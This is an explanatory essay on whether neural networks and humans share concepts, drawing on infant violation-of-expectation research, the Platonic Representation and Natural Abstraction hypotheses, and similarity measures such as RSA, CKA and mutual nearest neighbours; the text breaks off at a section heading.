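# Do neural networks converge on human-like concepts, and what infant cognition reveals

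## What a concept is, and how one is detected in an infant or a network

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples. People use them to recognise pictures, write text and predict what comes next in a video. Networks trained separately by different groups often organise what they learn in similar ways, and some researchers infer that capable networks will share the concepts people have. Developmental psychologists have spent decades studying what concepts babies have before they can talk or go to school. Researchers now use some of the psychologists' tests on networks too.

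In rough outline, one of these tests shows a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. Babies a few months old tend to look longer when an object vanishes like this than when it behaves normally. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran matched pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, through V-JEPA, a network that Meta built to predict missing parts of video. In most pairs, the network's prediction error was larger for the impossible video.

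The baby and the network both react, but what would each need to have inside for that reaction to show that it has the concept of an object, a thing that goes on existing when nobody can see it? The baby might just find an empty stage odd. The network might have learned that a patch of colour moving right usually turns up further to the right, which is a regularity about pictures and needn't involve objects.

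### Defining a concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main candidates for what a concept is: a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them), or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. Most cognitive scientists, including the Harvard developmental psychologist Susan Carey, take concepts to be mental representations. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), Carey treats concepts as the units of thought and holds that a concept gets its meaning from the set of things in the world it refers to and from part of the role it plays in inference. Much of what people infer about dogs reflects what they happen to believe about dogs rather than what the concept means, and Carey accepts that separating the two is the hard job for a theory like hers.

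The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts more strictly, as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts". It distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the information a thinker has stored about a kind of thing. Someone who learns that penguins can't fly changes their conception of birds but keeps the same concept.

A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a brain or a network. A concept is a representation that picks out a kind of thing and that a baby, adult or network uses across many situations to predict, infer or act. This definition does not require conscious thought, because nobody can check whether a six-month-old or a video model deliberates.

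The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that what a concept "picks out" can mean either what it refers to or what a thinker sorts under it. Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog on a dark night sorts the fox as a dog, but their concept still refers to dogs. In experiments, researchers can observe only the sorting, and must infer from it what the concept refers to.

The looser definition may be too permissive. The same encyclopedia raises doubts about whether infants' early representations of objects and agents are concepts at all. Carey credits infants with conceptual content because nobody can restate "object" or "goal" in terms of shapes, colours and paths of motion, and because infants hold these representations in memory and act on them. Some of this dispute is about the word "concept", but experiments can settle what a baby's or a network's representations respond to and what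 effects they have.

### Telling apart, carrying information, using, sharing

A person or a network can tell two kinds of thing apart without having a concept of either. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l*, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that they can do so without any representation of *r* that they could use in thought. Similarly, a network could accurately sort photographs of cows from photographs of camels using only the grass and sand in the backgrounds.

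A system can also carry information about a kind without having a concept of it. Activity in a network carries information about hidden balls if an outsider could work out from the activity whether a ball is behind the screen. Tree rings carry information about years in the same way, but a tree has no concept of a year. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss a related puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose some internal state occurs whenever a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in bad light. Why does the state stand for dogs, with the horse as a mistake, rather than for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, when the correlation fits both readings? Landau and Keren look for the answer in the state's function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it.

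*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes a 2009 experiment by Luo and colleagues that gives an idea of what using a concept looks like in a baby. Some six-month-olds first saw a box that moved by itself, and others saw an inert one. The box then rested behind a screen that, when raised, also covered the edge of a second screen. When the first screen was lowered, the box was gone. Babies who knew the box as inert reacted to this as a violation. Babies who knew it as a self-mover did not, presumably because they inferred that it had slipped behind the second screen. When Luo and colleagues removed the second screen, both groups reacted. A regularity in the images is hard to credit as the explanation, because both groups saw the same disappearance. The groups differed in what they knew about the box, and they seem to have combined that knowledge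 with the layout of the scene.

Two thinkers can have the same concept in several senses. One is that they apply their concepts to the same instances. On most current philosophical theories, they can share a concept in this sense even if they disagree a lot about those instances. For example, a person who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to arthritis.

Or they may draw the same inferences, which can fail even where the instances match. Babies under about eleven and a half months do not react when an object changes colour behind a screen. An eight-month-old and an adult can follow the same red ball, and only the adult shows any sign of expecting it to come out red. (Margoni and colleagues put this down to what babies register about an event, and think they may well know that objects keep their properties.)

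Whether two concepts are the same can also depend on how they relate to other concepts. Carey describes schoolchildren who have a single notion of heaviness where adults have separate concepts of weight and density. These children may agree with adults about which of two stones is heavier, but they say that one grain of rice weighs nothing. They also can't form a general rule about what floats, because they haven't yet separated density from weight.

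These differences matter for interpretability, which tries to read what a network is doing from its internal activity, and for telling a network what to value. An engineer who finds activity that goes along with lying, and labels it "deception", needs it to track deception in cases she hasn't tried, and she needs the network to be using it. An instruction not to harm people works as meant only if whatever the network has for "harm" and "people" covers the cases that people would cover, including strange ones that never came up in training, and agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence that it does.

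### How psychologists test infants

Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists mostly measure how long they look. In the older method, habituation, a baby sees one thing repeatedly until its looking time falls to a preset level, and then sees the old thing and a new one in turn. If the baby looks longer at the new one, this basic form of habituation shows that it can tell the two apart, but nothing more.

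The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation in the 1980s. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) tested a claim by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He had seen that babies under eight or nine months do not search for an object they have watched someone hide, and he concluded that they do not represent it as still existing. The new test did not require babies to search. The experimenters first habituated babies of five and a half months to a screen that swung through a half circle, like a drawbridge. Then they put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full half circle as if the box had gone.

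The babies looked longer at the impossible event, although it repeated the motion they had grown tired of. A preference for novelty should have made them look longer at the other event. The effect disappeared when the box stood out of the screen's path, so the full swing was not attractive in itself. Later versions use the same logic. If babies look longer at the event that breaks a rule, and controls exclude other reasons for looking, then the babies expected the rule to hold.

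Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 such studies with 1,899 infants and computed two differences for each:

*violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event*

*novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation event*

The violation effect averaged 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect 1.7. The two effects varied with different factors, which would be unexpected if infants were responding only to visual change. The novelty effect was larger after habituation than after a fixed number of warm-up trials, but the violation effect did not differ between the two procedures. The violation effect was smaller in older infants, while the novelty effect did not vary with age. These differences are decent evidence for two separate influences on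 looking, though Paulus (2022) argues that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions.

Choice tests come closer to showing whether an infant can use a concept. A baby who lifts a cushion to get at a ball is acting on a representation of the ball. In a test that Carey describes, infants keep track of the crackers in each of two buckets and choose which bucket to crawl to by comparing the amounts. Failure is ambiguous, because a baby who doesn't search may lack the concept, or may have it but be unable to plan the reach. Carey therefore gives success much more weight than failure.

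Brain recordings avoid the reaching problem. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up gamma-band activity, a fast electrical rhythm. *Neural signatures for sustaining object representations attributed to others* reports that Kaufman and colleagues found more of this activity over the temporal regions of six-month-olds' brains when an object went behind something than when it fell apart before leaving view. The object leaves view in both cases, but only the hidden object is still there to keep in mind. This is evidence that the brain carries information about the hidden object, but behavioural evidence is needed to show whether the infant uses it.

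The thesis of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed over several decades, draws on results from all these methods. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that infants have at least six systems, one each for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The object system represents things as solid and as moving on continuous paths. The agent system represents causal powers, goals and efficient action, and the place system represents distances and directions. The systems fall between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but they represent properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object. Spelke holds that they function from birth, that humans share them with many other animals, and that they stay in use throughout life. Researchers dispute whether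 the systems are innate. Carey defends a similar view with three systems, for objects, agents and number.

### How researchers test networks

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a video frame, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums, which gives a new list of numbers for the next layer. That list is the layer's activity, and the activity for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. In networks for vision, early layers often respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects.

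The network's weights start out random. In training, a program measures the error in the network's output by comparing it with a right answer, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In self-supervised learning, the right answer comes from the input itself. The program hides part of a video, and the network has to predict that part from the rest, with no human labels for objects or anything else. V-JEPA learns this way, but it predicts the representation of the hidden part rather than its pixels.

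Researchers can carry violation of expectation over to such a network almost unchanged. The network predicts the next stretch of video, and the distance between its prediction and the representation of what actually came takes the place of looking time. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, define the score for a pair of videos as

*surprise score = prediction error on the impossible video − prediction error on the possible video*

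and count a positive score as correct. ("Surprise" is a name for an error here and implies no feeling.) Controls matter as much as they do with babies. Garrido and colleagues gave the same videos to networks with random weights, in case something trivial in the pictures gave the answer away. On one set of object-permanence videos the trained networks were right about 86% of the time and the untrained ones about 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

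A network can score correctly because of prediction error away from the violation. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible, and compared the error there with the error over the whole prediction. They tested a small V-JEPA network early in its training on video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children. Of 150 pairs, the network got 47 right by both measures and 60 wrong by both. The measures disagreed on the other 43, and in 19 of those the overall score was right but the score at the violation was wrong. An ordinary test would count those 19 as successes, but they are poor evidence that the network expected anything about the object.

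Behaviour is the other external measure. Garrido and colleagues asked models that take in video and produce text which of two videos was impossible. This is closer to testing an adult than a baby, and it does not separate what the model represents from what it can put into words.

With a network, unlike a baby, researchers can also read every number inside. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity to test whether it contains some piece of information. Suppose a layer produces a list *h* of 1,000 numbers for each clip. A researcher labels several thousand clips by whether a ball is behind the screen. She uses some of them to fit 1,000 weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive when there is a hidden ball and negative when there isn't, then tests the probe on the rest. If it does well, the layer carries the information in a form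 that is easy to read. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could learn to work out the answer itself from information that the network never combined.

Similarity scores compare whole representations by measuring, across many inputs, whether those that lie close together in one network also lie close together in another, or in a human brain. They provide only indirect evidence about whether a concept has the same place among other concepts in both systems, because closeness between two pictures is a much less informative relation than an inference from one concept to another.

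Neither a probe nor a similarity score can establish that a network uses the information it carries, so researchers test this by changing the network's activity. Once they have found the direction *w* that goes with a hidden ball, they can add some of it to *h* while the network processes a clip with no ball, then let the later layers run and look at the prediction. If the network now predicts a ball rolling out from behind the screen, the later layers were using that direction to represent one. If the prediction doesn't change, the probe has most likely found information that the network carries but does not use. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a network, so researchers have to compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size. Landau and Keren argue that this kind of causal work, which traces which parts of a network act on which others to carry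 out a task, could show what its internal states represent.

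## The claim that networks converge, and the argument for it

Three hypotheses give reasons to expect networks to share concepts with each other, and perhaps with people, but they differ in the kinds of learner they cover and the cause they propose.

### Three versions of the claim

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they differ in design, training task and data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either come to represent the world that produces them.

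What converges, on this hypothesis, is each network's pattern of similarities between inputs. Write *f(x)* for the list of numbers that a network produces for an input *x*. The similarity of two inputs is then

*K(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂)*

which is large when the two lists point in similar directions. Suppose one network puts a photograph of a beach close to one of a harbour and far from one of a kitchen. A second network that does the same agrees with it about those three photographs, even if no individual number in one matches any number in the other.

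Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well across many visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They also compared vision networks given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities matched those of the vision networks. The match was still only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. Gröger and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that many of the measured effects disappear after correcting for network size, though some agreement about near neighbours remains.

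The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had made a broader claim three years earlier. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three parts:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
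- *Convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive architectures, meaning brains, networks or anything else that learns, will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague is more cautious in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). Kulveit expects that learners facing similar pressures in similar environments tend to arrive at similar concepts. Bodies converge in the same way. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but have similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. But the shark's shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same seas and look quite different. A concept could likewise depend on some feature of the learner's design, so that a learner without that feature would form a different concept in the same environment.

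Wentworth claims the most. His hypothesis covers nearly any capable learner, explicitly includes human concepts and attributes convergence to the world itself. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, as worded, covers only neural networks, and two networks can represent similar sets of inputs as alike without using any concept in the same way. Kulveit claims convergence under similar pressures and in similar environments, and he thinks this explains most of the evidence for the other two hypotheses. One reader of his post doubts that the difference matters much, since wings would not have evolved repeatedly if physics did not constrain how things can fly. That seems right about wings, but physics allows more than one way to hunt in water, and it could also allow more than one useful way to sort the world into concepts.

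### Natural latents

Wentworth's original statement left "natural" fairly vague, but Wentworth and Lorell (2025) define it in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain its observations, as a doctor uses an infection to explain both a fever and a cough.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions of the gas, and let *Λ* be the temperature. The temperature approximately meets two conditions:

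- *Mediation*: *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*. For someone who knows the temperature, the molecules in one region hold no further clue about the molecules in the other.
- *Redundancy*: *Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)*. Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Both conditions hold because the molecules keep colliding. The collisions are chaotic, so they erase nearly all information about where any molecule started, while quantities such as total energy stay fixed.

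Most other quantities fail one of the conditions. The complete state of the first region trivially mediates, but nobody could recover it from the second region. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, but it does not mediate, because the two regions still share information about how far above 20 degrees they are.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions, and they prove a theorem about translating between two minds. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X₁* and *X₂*, and each has a latent that mediates between the two regions. If Alice's latent is natural, then anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can calculate hers. Because Bob's latent mediates between the regions, it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since either region reveals it.

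The converse also holds. Bob could use all of *X₁* as his latent, or all of *X₂*, so Alice can guarantee a translation only if her latent can be worked out from either region alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In one worked example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing the second result leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

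This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. If Bob's latent is the complete state of a region, it contains the temperature only in the sense that the temperature can be calculated from it. Bob may never calculate it, and carrying information without using it is not enough for a concept. Wentworth and Lorell still expect learners to use natural latents, and they offer two intuitions for this without proving them. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that mediates, so it suits a system with limited room to pass information along. It is also the largest quantity that is redundant, so it suits a system that must not depend on any single input.

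Everyday concepts also fit the definition badly. In the comments on an online post also called *Natural Latents*, a reader pointed out that a single atom of a dog does not reveal that it belongs to a dog. The researchers agreed. They added that it is too weak to require only that the dog stay recognisable after losing any one atom, and that they were still looking for the right condition. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar concepts from the claim that this mathematics describes those concepts. Many systems could learn similar concepts of a dog even if the mathematics does not describe them.

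### The argument

The case for shared concepts runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has structure that supports compact summaries.
2. Learners under pressure to predict well and to save resources find these summaries.
3. Humans are learners of this kind, and so are neural networks.
4. So networks and humans share concepts.

The conclusion follows only if the learners find the *same* summaries and those summaries include human concepts. Most of the dispute is about these two additional assumptions.

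The claim about the world itself is hard to deny. In Wentworth's example, billions of variables could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets consistent results. Wentworth argues that something like this must be true quite often for science to work at all. Kulveit estimates that an atom-by-atom description of an apple would need around 10²⁵ numbers, while its position, momentum and a few other variables are often enough to predict what it will do. But an apple is an easy case. Wentworth and Lorell note that some systems have no natural latent, and nobody has shown that money or promises summarise the physical world in the same sense as an apple does.

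### Whether learners find the same summaries

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should end up in the same place.

One proposed reason for convergence is that networks now learn many tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness alone. If it also has to name animals and judge distances, far fewer representations will work. A second reason is that larger networks have more capacity, so if there is a best representation, they are more likely to be able to express it. Greater capacity could also make networks diverge, though, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third reason, that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and they hold that this tendency gets stronger with size.

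These reasons support the claim that the range of possible representations narrows, but they do not establish that only one remains. The point about capacity assumes from the start that there is a single best representation.

Huh and colleagues do prove convergence for an idealised world. This world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, which belong to no other event. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data, and under mild conditions, its similarities come to satisfy

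*f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant*

where *P(a, b)* is the probability of *a* and *b* occurring close together. For example, if rain and umbrellas each turn up 10% of the time and turn up together 5% of the time, they coincide five times as often as chance would produce, and the logarithm is about 1.6. Since pictures and sentences both match events one to one, the pictures coincide exactly as often as the sentences do. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on sentences therefore learn the same similarities.

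The one-to-one rule does not hold in the real world. "A man with a dog" fits many scenes, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision networks.

The proof also helps answer an objection in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that representations cannot converge on a statistical model of reality because such a model is not a representation. Representations could converge on a table of how much more often than chance things occur together. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest something closer to concepts, a record of which attributes each object has. They broke down networks' activity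 into features that are each active for only a few inputs, and found that these features often matched better between vision and language than the raw activity did.

The oldest difficulty for this part of the argument is that any finite set of data fits many concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules disagree about emeralds that no one examines before 2100.

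Which concepts count as simple depends on the vocabulary a learner starts with. Green may seem simpler than grue to us because the definition of grue mentions a date. But people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where bleen is grue with the two colours swapped, would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen". To them, green would be the contrived concept.

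A bias towards simplicity makes two learners agree only if the same things are simple for both. A network's design and training method determine what is simple for the network, and evolution partly determines what is simple for people. If Spelke is right, babies are born with systems for representing objects, agents and number, which a network with random weights lacks.

Grue itself is unlikely to be a problem for a vision network, because its photographs usually come without dates, but ordinary cases raise the same problem. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the photographs fit both "cow" and "cow-shaped thing on grass". A defender of the convergence claim can reply that one cow on a beach is enough to separate the two, and that larger and more varied data will contain one. This is a good reply for the cases that the data cover, but in other cases the learner's own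 biases determine which concept it learns.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, so it does not close this gap. It addresses a different worry, which they take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models could make identical predictions and still have quite different internal structures.

Another objection is that similarity depends on the dimensions used to measure it. A computer can store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and lightness, and colours that are close together in the first scheme may be far apart in the second. If concepts are clusters of similar things, natural concepts would seem to need a naturally correct choice of dimensions. A reader raised this objection under Kulveit's post, and another replied that research on natural abstractions usually relies on information theory, which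 needs no privileged dimensions. Mediation and redundancy depend on what can be inferred from what, which stays the same when somebody reversibly stretches or relabels the measurements. The second reader gave the example of a scatter of dots from two sources, warped until no clusters are visible, where the shortest description of the dots still includes two sources.

This reply answers the objection about dimensions but not the one about grue. Given the date of an emerald's first examination, anyone who knows its colour can work out whether it is grue, and vice versa. The two vocabularies carry the same information, so a measure that ignores vocabulary gives no reason to prefer either. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts, *X₁* and *X₂*, which builds in some agreement.

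### Data that people made

Networks may agree with each other simply because they all learn from people. People choose what to photograph, usually from eye level, and they write about what interests them. If a vision network and a language model both learn a category for cars, that category may reflect a real division in the world or only what photographers and writers have in common. A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that training a network to predict English captions directly pushes it to learn the categories of English. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias among researchers, who often set out to build systems that reason as humans do.

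The objection most weakens the claim that networks are discovering reality as it is. Landau and Keren distinguish this from a more modest claim, that networks arrive at similar statistical models of whatever produces their data. The modest claim could be enough for shared concepts. Training on human photographs and text is a reason to expect networks to learn human categories, but that reason depends on how companies currently train networks, and it would be weaker for a network that learned mainly from simulations or its own experiments.

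Kulveit separates several layers of shared environment. Everything in the universe shares physics, so he would expect even aliens to have concepts of arithmetic, approximate objects and causes. He would expect concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only from aliens who studied Earth or learned from human data. To test this, researchers need learners whose data people did not select or label. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looks for convergence in networks that predict the results of actions, a previously largely unexplored setting that is some way from captioned pictures. Infants are useful for the same reason, since whatever concepts they have before language cannot come from captions.

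### Senses, scale and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that concepts depend on the observer. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will form a concept of blue. Concepts also depend on goals. Suppose two players with limited memory can change the pixels in a grid of 36 black or white pixels, one at a time. One player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white rim around a black centre. The first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". A player with plenty of memory might need no concepts at all, since it could store the right move for every pixel separately. This last case is awkward for Huh and colleagues' argument, because larger networks have more room to store moves this way.

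In his reply to the post, Wentworth says that different senses slow convergence but don't prevent it. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once their science was good enough. He accepts that if capable systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of his hypothesis. He adds that the goals must require general abilities, which the pixel game does not. He expects narrower systems to use different subsets of a single, discrete set of natural concepts. A system could do without these concepts by simulating every particle, but that would take an enormous amount of computation, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use them.

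The condition about general abilities makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can blame any failure to converge on a lack of ability. That defence becomes less convincing as networks become more capable.

Scale raises a similar problem. The temperature of a gas is redundant only across regions that contain many molecules. An observer can learn very little about it from three molecules, and an observer the size of three molecules would have little use for the concept. This counts against the idea that temperature is the natural summary for every possible observer. The problem matters less when asking whether today's networks share concepts with people, because cameras and writers mostly record the world at the human scale.

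### From networks to people

Even if networks converge on the same representations, people may have converged on different ones. Networks have a lot in common that people lack, including similar training methods and exposure to far more words than any child hears. They also lack people's bodies, needs and evolutionary history. Showing that networks converge with humans therefore requires separate evidence.

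Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' representations resemble brain activity, and others in which networks' measures of similarity between images match people's judgements of which images look alike. They also report that language models arrange colour words much as human perception arranges colours, and that the statistics of which colours occur together in photographs produce roughly the same arrangement. Language models could have inherited the arrangement from people, who write about colours as they see them. The photograph result is harder to explain that way, though engineers design cameras to suit human eyes.

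*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if networks approach an ideal representation as they improve, and brains share that representation, then larger and more competent models should match brain activity more closely. Researchers can test this, but a closer match would be only indirect evidence about concepts, as any similarity score is.

Average agreement can also hide disagreement about unusual cases. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison, agree more about common words than rare ones. They attribute this to noise from scarce data. Kulveit gives the example of an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples but confidently labels one a toaster after someone makes a barely visible change to it.

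## Measuring whether two representations are alike

The individual numbers in two networks' activity don't necessarily correspond, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. Most studies of convergence measure this with one of three scores, which can give very different results for the same pair of networks.

### Three scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers also use it to compare brains with networks. The researcher takes every pair of inputs and computes how far apart the two representations are, separately in each system. She then ranks the pairs from closest to furthest in each system and correlates the two rankings. For *m* pairs without ties,

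*RSA = 1 − 6 × Σ (difference in rank)² / (m × (m² − 1))*

A score of 1 means that both systems put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The score depends only on the order, so it stays the same if one system stretches all its large distances.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes as well. The researcher subtracts each network's average activity from all its representations and then fills in a table of similarities, where each entry is the product *f(x₁) · f(x₂)* for two inputs. If *A(i, j)* and *B(i, j)* are the entries for inputs *i* and *j* in the two networks, then

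*CKA = Σ A(i, j) × B(i, j) / √( Σ A(i, j)² × Σ B(i, j)² )*

where the sums run over all pairs, including each input paired with itself. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a whole representation, or enlarging it evenly in all directions, makes no difference to it. Stretching the representation in one direction does.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is the simplest. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* closest other inputs in each network and counts how many are on both lists:

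*mKNN = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)*

This score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, on their order within the list, or on anything outside the list. Huh and colleagues used it with *k* = 10 to compare vision and language networks. Their best score of 0.16 means that, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours were the same in both networks.

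### Four items in two systems

Suppose two systems represent a cat, a dog, a car and a bus with a single number each. The first system gives them 0, 1, 4 and 6, and the second gives them 2, 0, 6 and 5. The distances are then:

| Pair | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 2 |
| car–bus | 2 | 1 |
| dog–car | 3 | 6 |
| cat–car | 4 | 4 |
| dog–bus | 5 | 5 |
| cat–bus | 6 | 3 |

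In both systems the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the bus. With *k* = 1, mKNN is therefore 1, the highest possible score.

RSA is much lower. The distances are the whole numbers from 1 to 6, so they are also the ranks. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 20. With six pairs, RSA is 1 − 120/210, or about 0.43.

For CKA, subtracting each system's average leaves −2.75, −1.75, 1.25 and 3.25 in the first system and −1.25, −3.25, 2.75 and 1.75 in the second. Each entry in a system's similarity table is the product of two of that system's numbers. The numerator of the formula is 333.1 and the denominator is 517.6, so CKA is about 0.64.

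The right score depends on the question. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, but the cat–bus pair is the furthest apart in the first system and the closest of the animal–vehicle pairs in the second. RSA and CKA can also give different results. A third system that assigns the four items the values 0, 1, 40 and 60 ranks the pairs by distance in the same order as the first, so RSA between the two is 1, but CKA is 0.98 because the distances are in different proportions.

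### Why large networks score high by chance

Even a perfect mKNN score is weaker evidence of similarity here than it seems, because each item has only three possible neighbours and a random guess would be right a third of the time. Comparisons between real networks also have a chance level, which for CKA depends on the size of the networks. This complicates the claim that larger and better networks are more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways in which size alone can raise a score.

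One is width, the number *d* of values in a representation. Long lists of random numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular to each other. If *d* is large compared with the number of inputs *n*, an unstructured network's similarity table has large entries where an input is compared with itself and tiny entries everywhere else. Any other such network has almost the same table, whatever it has learned, so CKA between the two is high. For random numbers, the chance level of CKA is of order *d/n* when *d* is well below *n*, and about a half when *d* equals *n*.

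Real activity is less random than this, since many of a network's numbers rise and fall together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact chance level in terms of effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activity varies. If both networks have an effective dimension of 100 and are compared on 1,024 inputs, the average CKA for randomly matched inputs is 100/1,023, or about 0.1.

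Width also inflates the scores of networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a pair of idealised networks. Even if the pair's true CKA, measured on unlimited inputs, is 0.25, the CKA measured on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

Width has no such effect on mKNN. With 1,023 candidates, each of an input's 10 nearest neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its 10 nearest in an unrelated network, so the chance level is *k/(n − 1)*, or about 0.01. RSA's chance level also stays near zero, because unrelated orderings do not correlate on average.

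The other cause is depth, the number of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one produces 768 scores. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 768 would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still produce more scores to choose from. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA was clearly higher for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two.

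### Calibrating a score by shuffling

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level directly for each pair of networks:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the photograph of a beach now goes with the caption for a kitchen. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
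4. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the scores exceed.

The calibrated score is then

*calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)*

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A perfect score stays at 1. Step 3 matters because the best of many shuffled scores benefits from the same number of tries as the best real one. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best leaves some of the inflation in place.

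Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision network, and shuffling gives a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.25. A larger language model has a CKA of 0.55 with the same vision network, but its threshold is 0.40, so its calibrated score is (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), which is also 0.25. The raw score rises with model size, which suggests convergence, but the calibrated score stays the same.

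The method assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If a collection had ten photographs of each dog, the shuffles would have to keep each dog's photographs together.

### What remained of the convergence trend

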